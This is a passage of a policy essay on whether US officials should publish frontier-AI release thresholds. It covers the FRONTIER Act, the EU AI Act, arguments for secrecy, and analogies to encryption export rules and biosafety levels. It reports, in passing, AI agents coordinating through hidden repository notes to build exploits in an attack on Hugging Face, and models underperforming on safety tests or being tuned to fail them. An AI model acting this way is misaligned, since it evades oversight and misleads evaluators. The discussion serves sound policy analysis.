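The EU differs from California mainly in that a regulator can act on its own judgement. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In principle, the Commission could therefore reject a company's threshold as too lenient. But it would do so after the company had chosen the threshold, and it has published no value of its own, so a developer could not know in advance whether the Commission would accept its choice. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on each model, but need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or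 reduce the risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text, H.R. 9925, grew out of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. On the same day, the president signed Executive Order 14409 and OpenAI published its blueprint. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, then put the rules for frontier models into a separate bill. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

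**Coverage.** The July text applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Like California's law, it counts training after the main run, so it would cover Tern, the fictional model from earlier. The bill covers only models designed for general use, so it would exclude a specialised biological model regardless of how much computation was used to train it. It does not exempt open models, and it treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that may require a new risk assessment.

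A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is odd because the bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms. If a model trained with 10^25 operations matched today's best models, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold by regulation to cover it.

**Unacceptable harm.** The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California's SB 53 but covers more kinds of cyber misuse. It includes the unsupervised attacks that SB 53 covers, and also help with a "cyber weapon", which it lists with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both Tern's seven successes with a skilled operator and its two unaided successes could therefore matter under the bill.

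The definition is also unclear about which baseline to use. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". That suggests comparing what people can do with a new model to what they can do without any foundation model, which would put Tern's uplift at 15 percentage points instead of 2. But the clause on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a competitor's model, already on sale, makes the same assistance publicly available. If Congress doesn't resolve this, companies and officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same trial.

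**Acceptable risk.** Unlike SB 53, the bill has a general test of whether safeguards are good enough. They must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The principle is sensible, since a tiny risk shouldn't be enough to ban a very useful model, but it is a poor threshold for approval. Suppose Tern would bring $20 billion in economic benefits and had a 50% chance of causing one incident that did $2 billion of damage. A reviewer who simply compared the expected damage of $1 billion with the benefits would accept the safeguards, despite a 50% chance of what the bill defines as a catastrophe.

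The bill would also allow a more cautious reviewer to give catastrophes extra weight. It doesn't specify how to compare deaths with profits, or whether it matters that the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. Reviewers would also need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which Koessler and colleagues judged too unreliable for deciding releases.

**Audits.** Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own policy. The auditor's fee could not depend on the result. For the largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also have to judge whether the policy and safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months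 and have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. This second check has no equivalent in SB 53 and is the bill's most important addition.

The verifiers might set the thresholds in practice. To get a licence, each would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and officials would have to find the plan adequate. The July text doesn't require anyone to publish these plans, and two verifiers could use different pass marks. Developers would hire their own verifier, so they would have some reason to prefer a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the bill would require officials to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing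 the licence would have to be the main deterrent.

Officials could perhaps set thresholds themselves. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for company policies, and those requirements must address how a developer identifies its thresholds. Read broadly, that might allow the Under Secretary to set a specific value. But the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which suggests that they intended something more limited. Either way, officials would have to publish a draft and take public comments, which they did not do for the August framework.

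**Blocking a release.** A bad assessment would not stop a launch. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. It could also cover a company's internal use, which would have been relevant to the breach at Hugging Face.

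Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. This is the only place where the July text requires officials to write down a standard for passing, and it applies only after they have decided that a model is dangerous. Even so, it would have improved on the June export controls, because Anthropic would have been told in writing how good its repair had to be. The Secretary would also have had to publish the decision to lift the order, with redactions where needed, so other developers could have learned from it.

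If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, officials must apply them to the model before making the formal finding that a longer order requires. This provision could discourage publication, because officials have more freedom when there are no published methods.

**Publication.** Developers would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of their risk assessments, no later than its release. They could delay publication while the model was available only under a confidentiality agreement made for security reasons, provided they sent the report to the Under Secretary. This exception would fit a period of trusted-partner access. The public would also get redacted versions of the audits and assessments. Officials could see the full versions, which would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

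If Congress passed the July text on 1 January 2027 and officials licensed the first verifier on the day the rules were due, a company could wait 18 months, until the end of June 2028, before hiring one for the new checks.

### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of this by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged House leaders to act. They called the summer's incidents, which included the attack on Hugging Face, "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

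The proposals have become stronger since then. On 19 November three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

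The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The comparison fits the June restrictions, but the executive order itself rules out licensing. A licensing law would also make it much harder to leave "adequate" undefined, as officials can when they only give advice, because they would need some basis for treating two companies alike when granting or refusing licences.

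None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have, by barring states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The change affects who could set a threshold, because under the July text a state that wanted to require a particular test and publish the results would probably have had to wait for the federal government to act. Under the newer versions, California could act first, though requirements might then differ between states.

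Separately, the White House's "SI Force" has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. With no public federal standard, auditors may well have to assess each company against its own policy, as they would under the FRONTIER Act's annual audit.

### Guidance and proposals from outside Congress

NIST had already tried a voluntary approach. Its draft guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, describes how a developer should anticipate misuse, test for it and decide whether to release a model, but each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The draft is most useful as a guide to good testing.

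OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine each model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk that remains given both. It would recommend improvements but could not approve or block a release. Khan proposes that the developer make the final decision, then publish the findings and explain how it responded.

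This would give the public much more information than it gets now. If CAISI found that a model helped novices with dangerous biology and the company released it anyway, customers, investors and courts could see that. Public embarrassment may be enough to make a large company fix a serious fault, but it would be less effective against a company that had little reputation to lose or was racing a competitor.

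Unlike the executive order, the blueprint calls for a fixed period for each CAISI evaluation and clear thresholds for when an updated model needs another one. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or computers, the company could launch without penalty. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using a frontier model on government systems unless the model had been through a recognised safety evaluation, but it does not require the model to have done well. Nor does it propose a level of cyber or biological ability that should count as too dangerous.

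Anthropic's framework from the same month would also legally require testing. Both companies already have large teams that do such tests, and the requirement would be more expensive for a smaller developer.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of advocacy groups that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They argue that companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and have not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. This is a good argument for taking the decision away from the companies, but the government would still have to decide where the threshold should be. If it lacked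 the expertise to do so, it might adopt the industry's numbers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, comes closer to filling the gap by proposing that officials publish hazard levels within six months. Every company would then have to compare its model with the same scale. The short deadline would probably make the first levels rough, especially for biology, where researchers still disagree about how to interpret the main laboratory trial. Even rough public levels would have an advantage over the companies' own thresholds, because critics could point out a mistake once and officials could correct it for everyone.

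International agreement is further off. The Paris Call, a declaration from the same month, sets no common risk limits. A developer that found American limits too strict might face different ones in other countries, as might a model's users.

### Do the necessary tests exist?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that several proposals rely on test methods that do not yet exist. If a law requires a verifier to confirm that safeguards are adequate but nobody knows how to measure adequacy, the verifier will either refuse to sign or sign a statement that means little. METR's split verdicts on Anthropic show that this concern is realistic.

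The proposals partly address the problem. Khan would introduce compulsory evaluation only after CAISI had built up its expertise, and would pay outside organisations to develop better methods. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to plan for keeping their methods up to date, and would revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. These measures are reasonable for tests that become outdated, but weaker where no good test exists, because OpenAI's plan could postpone compulsory evaluation indefinitely and the FRONTIER Act relies on officials being able to recognise an adequate method.

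The objection is more serious for some risks than for others. A law could already use the existing cyber tests, and written exams for the lower biological thresholds. The objection is strongest for help to trained scientists and for entirely new biological threats. Congress could require the existing tests immediately. Where those tests can't rule out the danger, it could require every developer to take the precautions that some companies now take voluntarily. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for better tests, because they could avoid the extra precautions only with a convincing test.

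## Why publish the criteria, and what could stay secret?

If officials adopted the existing cyber tests as a standard, they would still have to decide how much of it to publish. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused the request for the August framework and related records, saying it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. In Mitchell's Daily Signal report *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

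A release standard contains several kinds of information, and only some of them would help an attacker. Chilson's distinction is therefore more useful than the government's approach, which treated the whole framework as secret.

### What publication would achieve

A developer that knows the criteria can plan for them. Filters, user vetting and secure data centres take months or years to build, and De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. The August framework gives developers little help in predicting this. One of Axios' sources summed up the framework's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Officials did not let companies at the August briefing scan or photograph the final text, so even those companies are working from memory.

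The order partly addresses this by letting a developer ask whether a particular model would be covered, but a reply about one model doesn't help a company decide a year ahead how many security staff to hire. Publishing the criteria wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it. But with a published test, a developer could try early versions and see how close they came to the threshold.

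Publication would also let outsiders compare cases. Officials treated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google very differently over the summer, and they may have been following one sensible rule or no rule at all. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that full secrecy leaves customers, smaller developers, researchers and policymakers unable to judge whether officials are consistent.

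Auditors outside a bank need to know what counts as a violation, and Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the same applies to AI companies, as he explains in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. The comparison is fair, but bank regulators publish their rules and keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, so it supports publishing the criteria more than publishing every result.

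Favouritism and retaliation are easier to see when officials have committed to a rule. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, notes that some people would call the June action against Anthropic retaliation, given the company's earlier dispute with the Defense Department. But it argues that officials needed a trusted, standard process for evaluating the evidence and choosing a proportionate remedy even if the government's technical case was sound. Such a process would protect an honest government as well as a mistreated company, because officials could show that they would have restricted any model with the same weakness.

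Recent changes at the government's own testing body make this more pressing. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the body's staff, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, now report informally to a White House office. (The article calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, instead of CAISI.) Even with published criteria, an official who disliked a company could order a more thorough search for faults in its model.

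Outside experts can also find mistakes in published criteria, as they have in other technical standards. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in one of its methods could have kept a secret means of predicting the output. They could check this because the specification was public. But publication didn't make officials act on the problem, and NIST didn't withdraw the method until 2014, after news reports had linked the weakness to the NSA.

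The AI reviews have no published specification for outsiders to check. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, told The Morning Dispatch (*The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*) that the public can't examine the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. The NSA has excellent cybersecurity experts, so outsiders might find few errors in a hacking test, but they would probably contribute more in biology, where the evidence is harder to interpret.

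Some Republicans have asked for publication too. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina praises the NSA's expertise but asks the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek let American businesses avoid unsafe products. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the halt to CAISI's reports as a pause while officials implemented the order. The halt was apparently still in force in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

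Customers and allies need to know which risks a cleared model was tested for. De Mooy suggests that companies might volunteer more readily if they could tell customers that a model had completed the 30-day review. Without published criteria, a hospital might take that statement as a general assurance of safety, even if nobody had tested the model for biological-weapons risk.

Foreign governments have the same difficulty. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that US allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration meant to apply the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If British testers knew that an American review had covered hacking thoroughly and biology hardly at all, they could focus on biology.

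### The September letter

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The signatories accept that officials may have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but they say the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

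The signatories worry first about accountability, because the government gets priority access to very powerful technology and can then restrict everyone else's access. They also argue that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that keeping it known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

The argument about competition depends on how much the large companies gained. A review takes time and money, and a company that knows the terms in advance can reduce both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google edited a draft, so they know much more than a company that relies on press reports. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, although Forlini's sources said some small companies were at the August briefing.

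Most small companies apparently fall outside the framework, so the direct burden of a review is mainly on the large companies that helped write the terms. Secrecy most harms a company that is about to reach the frontier and has no White House contacts.

Officials could fix much of this without publishing anything. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* suggests that including open-source developers would resolve most of the complaint about competition. Officials could also brief members of Congress in private. But only publication answers the accountability argument, because even if every developer and member of Congress had read the framework, the public still couldn't tell whether officials were following it.

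### The case for secrecy

Officials have not explained in any detail why the framework should stay secret, so other people have had to supply the reasoning. Mitchell reports two defences of the decision: national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. The published accounts of the October refusal don't explain how disclosure would do damage.

Publishing a threshold risks revealing what the government can do or what it fears. Suppose the NSA's threshold counted successful attacks on a particular industrial controller. A foreign intelligence service could infer that American officials consider the controller important and vulnerable. If the test used flaws the NSA had discovered and kept for its own operations, publishing the test would reveal them too. Even the number alone might be informative, since a high threshold could suggest that American defenders think they can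 handle anything below it.

The risk of publishing a threshold depends largely on how specific it is. OpenAI already publishes its Critical level and announces when a model reaches it. A foreign intelligence service would learn little more from a government threshold based on common browsers and operating systems. If officials needed to test attacks on a sensitive system, they could keep that part of the criteria classified and publish the rest.

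Campus Technology raises a related concern, that detailed benchmarks could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. The Next Web says a published framework would tell sophisticated adversaries what reviewers check and what they don't, and considers this the best argument available to the administration. It is right that the 28 organisations don't address this argument, beyond conceding that officials may withhold some portions.

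The concern that published criteria would give attackers a roadmap is weaker for cybersecurity than it first appears. Anyone can already measure a model's hacking ability with public tests such as Cybench and ExploitBench. Knowing that reviewers had not tested a particular skill would help an attacker choose where to look, but the attacker could test the model for that skill anyway once it was on sale. Outside experts could also use that knowledge to tell officials about the gap before the release.

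The case for secrecy is stronger in biology. A list of the specific abilities that most worry officials would point would-be attackers towards those abilities. OpenAI gave much the same reason for withholding its pandemic experts' findings. But a biological threshold could state how much a model may improve novices' performance on a harmless stand-in task, or what score it may get on a written exam, without naming a disease or a method.

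#### Tuning a model to the test

Developers may also tune their models to a test they know. This could be worse in a safety review than in an ordinary benchmark, because the developer wants a low score. Under the earlier illustrative rule, a model exceeds the threshold if it can exploit at least 5 of 20 listed flaws. A model that can exploit 40 per cent of flaws of this kind would exploit about 8 of the 20 and exceed the threshold. If officials published the 20 flaws in advance, the developer could train the model to fail on those, and it would score zero while being as dangerous as before.

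Now suppose officials publish the rule but draw 20 fresh flaws for each review, so the developer doesn't know which ones to suppress. If the results are independent, the model's chance of scoring below 5 is about 5 per cent. The test stays useful because the flaws are secret, even though everyone knows the threshold and the type of task.

A published threshold can still encourage developers to aim just below it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded published limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance as its restricted A100 chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The department took until October 2023 to replace the rule with one that covered the A800.

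Officials sometimes want AI developers to aim below the threshold, since a developer that removes hazardous biology from the training data to stay under a limit has made the model safer. The chip case shows the risk of choosing measures poorly, because Nvidia changed the one that mattered less to many customers. Keeping the limits secret would have made that harder, but exporters would not have known which chips they could legally sell.

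#### Ageing rules and licensing

Written rules do become outdated quickly, as the compute thresholds show. Mitchell found that some people in the industry excused the lack of guidance because the framework would change with the technology. For instance, officials had told companies that they might extend it to open models. An unpublished document is easier to change because nobody outside the process will complain about the revision.

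Secret criteria go out of date just as fast as published ones, and fewer people can notice. Officials could date each version and mark the changes, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can revise voluntary guidance without the long procedure that binding regulations require, so publication should delay a revision by days or weeks rather than a year.

The last major objection is that published criteria may become a licensing system. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how this happened in China. The government began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its conformity with "core socialist values". Loesel fears that the US government could similarly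 go from asking for safeguards against cyber weapons to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel wrote in May, before the order, and objected to government vetting itself, not to publication. The strongest argument against publication is probably that insurers, government buyers and courts can insist on a standard only if they can read it. Once a "voluntary" standard is published, a company that ignores it may be unable to get insurance or sell to large customers.

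Several critics argue that keeping the framework secret hasn't stopped it from becoming de facto licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the unpublished framework voluntary "in name only". hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the incentives are coercive, partly because the government helps choose which partners get early access. Whether or not they are right about licensing, the gradual change that Loesel fears would be easier to make in secret. If the published condition for release concerned cyber weapons, developers and voters would notice when officials added a condition about political opinions.

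Publishing the criteria limits officials' freedom to respond to a danger that nobody anticipated, because a developer could point to the published threshold and insist that its model had passed. A standard could let officials depart from the criteria in exceptional cases if they gave written reasons, but frequent departures would make the criteria worthless.

### Separating the layers

Each objection applies to only some parts of a standard. The table divides a standard into six layers, with a suggestion for how much of each the government could publish.

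| Layer | Main risk of publishing it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of harm | Very small, since companies and state laws already list them | The full list, with the actors and the scale of damage it covers |
| Threshold levels | Hints about what the government can do or fears; developers may aim just below | The levels, except those that concern a sensitive system |
| Test methods | Gaps in the review; in biology, details that could teach someone | The type of test, number of trials, computing budget and minimum elicitation |
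| Test items | Developers can train on them; some may describe real weaknesses | Nothing before use; old cyber items after owners have repaired the flaws |
| Individual results | Trade secrets; a guide to which model helps with what | Whether the model exceeded each threshold, and overall cyber scores |
| Outcomes and reasons | Reasons may describe a weakness that attackers can still use | The outcome at once, and full reasons after the repair |

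Tuning mainly affects test items, although the chip case shows that it can affect thresholds too. Thresholds and methods age, but a category such as "attacks on computer systems" may stay accurate for decades. The licensing objection applies to the whole standard, so splitting the standard into layers doesn't address it.

De Mooy proposes that the government publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and give prompt notice of any restriction and its basis. In De Mooy's view, classification should protect specific technical findings but not the "existence, duration, or outcome" of a review. There are so few frontier developers that anyone could match these figures to particular companies. That seems tolerable for outcomes, because customers will notice anyway when a product is late or disappears.

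Individual results require more care, but governments already publish some. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 gave the model's cyber scores without instructions for repeating the attacks. A biological assessment might state only that a model exceeded the threshold for novices. If officials added that the model was unusually good at one stage of making a weapon, they would be telling anyone who could get access where it would be most useful.

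Whether information should be public sometimes depends on timing. If officials had described the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June, they would have helped people use it. After Anthropic strengthened the safeguards, officials could have published how reliable the bypass had been, what it gave access to, and how much of it the fix had to block. Other developers could then have tested their own products against the same requirement.

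Officials also need to consider what someone could learn by combining layers. A published threshold of 5 flaws in 20 and an announcement that a model exceeded it reveal only that the model scored more than 5. If the officials' reasons also named the type of software involved, an attacker would know where the model was strongest. Someone should therefore check all the documents together before publishing any of them.

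### How other fields divide public from secret

#### Encryption exports

De Mooy compares AI review to export controls on encryption. For decades the US government has published the key lengths, in bits, that determine whether a product needs official attention, while keeping its assessment methods classified. In the 1990s companies could export mass-market software fairly freely if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Today's control list starts above 56 bits for the most common type of encryption. Of the six layers, the government published the threshold and withheld the methods and the reasons.

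The limits did hint at what the government could do, as many people suspected that officials had chosen 40 bits because the NSA could break such keys. Publishing the number also let outsiders show when it was out of date. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to find one using a network of ordinary computers. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. These demonstrations helped persuade officials to relax the rules.

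An encryption key's length is much easier to use as a threshold than a model's ability. The developer chooses the length, anyone can read it in the product's specification, and each additional bit doubles the work of trying every key. A model's specification doesn't show how well the model can hack. The best equivalent in AI is training compute, which is as convenient but a much worse guide to danger.

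#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When an American agency discovers a software flaw, officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and law enforcement. The policy was secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for it and obtained a redacted version in 2015. In November 2017 the first Trump administration published a charter for the process.

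The charter names the agencies that take part and makes the NSA the secretariat. It sets a timetable and lists factors for officials to consider, such as how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. The government withheld the flaws, the individual decisions and an annex on exceptions. The charter is the closest precedent for the AI framework because it involves some of the same offices and the same conflict between attack and defence. It also suggests that officials can describe how a sensitive decision works without exposing its subject matter.

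However, the charter lists considerations for officials to weigh and sets no thresholds. No company needs to predict the result, but outsiders can't use the list to check whether officials treated two similar flaws alike. The government didn't publish an annual count of outcomes until more than seven years after the charter. That count, for fiscal year 2023, included the number of flaws agencies had disclosed, 39, but not the number they had kept. An AI framework published in the same style would satisfy Chilson's request to know how the programme works, but developers would still not know how to pass.

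#### Validation of cryptographic products

Under FIPS 140, a US government standard, NIST and its Canadian partner validate the components that encrypt data in software and hardware. NIST publishes the requirements for four levels of security, the methods for testing them and a list of every validated product. Accredited private laboratories test the products. The manufacturers' source code and detailed designs and the laboratories' full reports stay confidential.

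NIST's automated system sends each product new test problems, so the manufacturer can't store the answers. Drawing 20 new flaws for each AI review would work similarly. FIPS 140 also shows how a standard can harden into a wider requirement, as critics of publication fear. It binds federal agencies, but manufacturers have to get their products validated to sell to them, and some private buyers ask for validation too.

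The comparison with encryption testing fails because the incentives differ and a failed result is harder to interpret. An encryption product that solves new problems correctly is doing what the buyer wants, so the manufacturer wants it to pass. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer benefits if the model fails. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers didn't draw the ability out, or because it recognised the test and underperformed. Publishing the method and using new problems doesn't show which of these happened.

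#### Biosafety levels

Even in biology, US officials have published risk categories and safety levels while withholding details that would help a thief. Health agencies publish guidance that sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels, describes the practices, equipment and building design for each, and recommends levels for many known organisms. The government also publishes the list of the most dangerous organisms and toxins, which laboratories must register to hold, but a 2002 law restricts disclosure of which laboratory holds what.

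Anthropic loosely based its own AI safety levels on this system. Both require stronger safeguards for greater hazards, but a model's capabilities are harder to classify in advance than an organism's hazards. Experts can usually assign a known organism to a level before the work begins, because they know how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. A new model has many abilities that its developer discovers only by testing, and an update can change them. A biosafety level also applies to a particular laboratory, while people can use a released model anywhere.

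### What a published threshold can't show

A public threshold doesn't show that anyone tested the model well. In 2017 researchers found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could sometimes calculate a private key from the matching public one. Products that used the library had passed validation under FIPS 140, a public standard, after accredited laboratories tested them and missed the flaw.

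The same could happen with a model if weak elicitation kept its score below a published threshold. Publishing the computing budget, the number of attempts and the experts' hours would let readers spot an obviously weak test, but they couldn't confirm that a test was good because they couldn't examine the transcripts or repeat the attempts. Confirming that would require an independent reviewer with access to the model and the secret test items.

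The quality of testing also depends on the people doing it. ABC News describes the government's testing centre as a tiny division without a permanent leader. Publishing an ambitious standard would not give the centre the staff to test several new models against it each month.

Publishing a vague standard does not make it precise, as the developers' published thresholds show. The White House could release the framework and still leave its main terms undefined.

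A published standard may also measure the wrong thing. De Mooy points out that reviewers assess models one at a time, although dangerous abilities increasingly come from several models sharing information and tools. The attack on Hugging Face is an example. According to Nolan, two OpenAI researchers traced the attack to early May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up the work. A threshold for what one copy of a model can do alone might have missed that ability, whether or not the threshold was public.

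## Who should decide, by when, and with what appeal?

Suppose officials published the illustrative cyber threshold described earlier, which a model exceeds if it can exploit at least 5 of 20 listed flaws, and the fictional model Tern exploited six. Tern's developer would know that Tern was over the limit, but not who decides what happens next, how long the decision takes, or whether anyone has the legal power to make it wait. If the developer believed the testers had wrongly counted two of the six, it would not know whom to tell. Another company with the same score could launch weeks earlier because its reviewers worked faster or its executives had better contacts.

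De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle. In August 2026, De Mooy proposed judging the review process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| De Mooy's question | Answer on the public record |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capability above a classified level, as judged by the NSA's director |
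| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to partners; nothing about expiry |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | Developers and officials together; no published criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order creates no right that a court could enforce |
| What will the public learn, and when? | The order doesn't require any public report on reviews |

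A framework could answer all five questions and still be a poor safety standard, because none of them covers what a model must do to pass. De Mooy wants written reasons "tied to published standards", but those standards could be as vague as "adequate safeguards". The checklist also leaves out whether the people deciding understand the risk. De Mooy's example of a capability that should trigger review is automated hacking, so a framework that ignored biology could still do well on the checklist.

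### Which agency decides?

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered but makes nobody responsible for deciding whether a covered model is safe to release.

The NSA understands hacking as well as any agency. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, in charge of judging commercial products, using criteria that never go through public comment. Foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency.

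The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and local governments defend their networks, is one of the agencies designing the framework. The NSA's director must consult CISA's director before designating a model. CISA probably knows the most about how quickly a rural hospital can install a software fix. The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, formally has only an advisory role, but that office drafted the framework and handled the lists of trusted partners.

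The order doesn't mention CAISI, but officials rely on it. At a House hearing in July, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the bureau had done its own analysis before restricting Anthropic's models. Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

CAISI has few resources for that job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reports. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. At the prices used earlier, a single cyber test of 5,841 runs would cost about $290,000, or 3 per cent of CAISI's annual budget, excluding the cost of staff to design the test and read the results.

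It is also becoming less clear who runs CAISI (now CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the National Cyber Director and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, some argue that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear politics will influence its findings.

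That month the president also chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A developer that disputes a test result could now plausibly take it to the NSA, the Commerce Department, Clayton, Kratsios or the National Cyber Director.

None of the bodies that the order puts in charge of the framework specialises in health or biodefence. The order lets officials coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they could bring in that expertise. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms, and the Energy Department's national laboratories do biological research and have long experience of classified work. CAISI, which already tests models for biological risk, could run the tests while government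 biologists with security clearances judged the models' answers. The standard would then have to specify whose view prevails if the NSA is satisfied but the biologists object.

### Outside assessors

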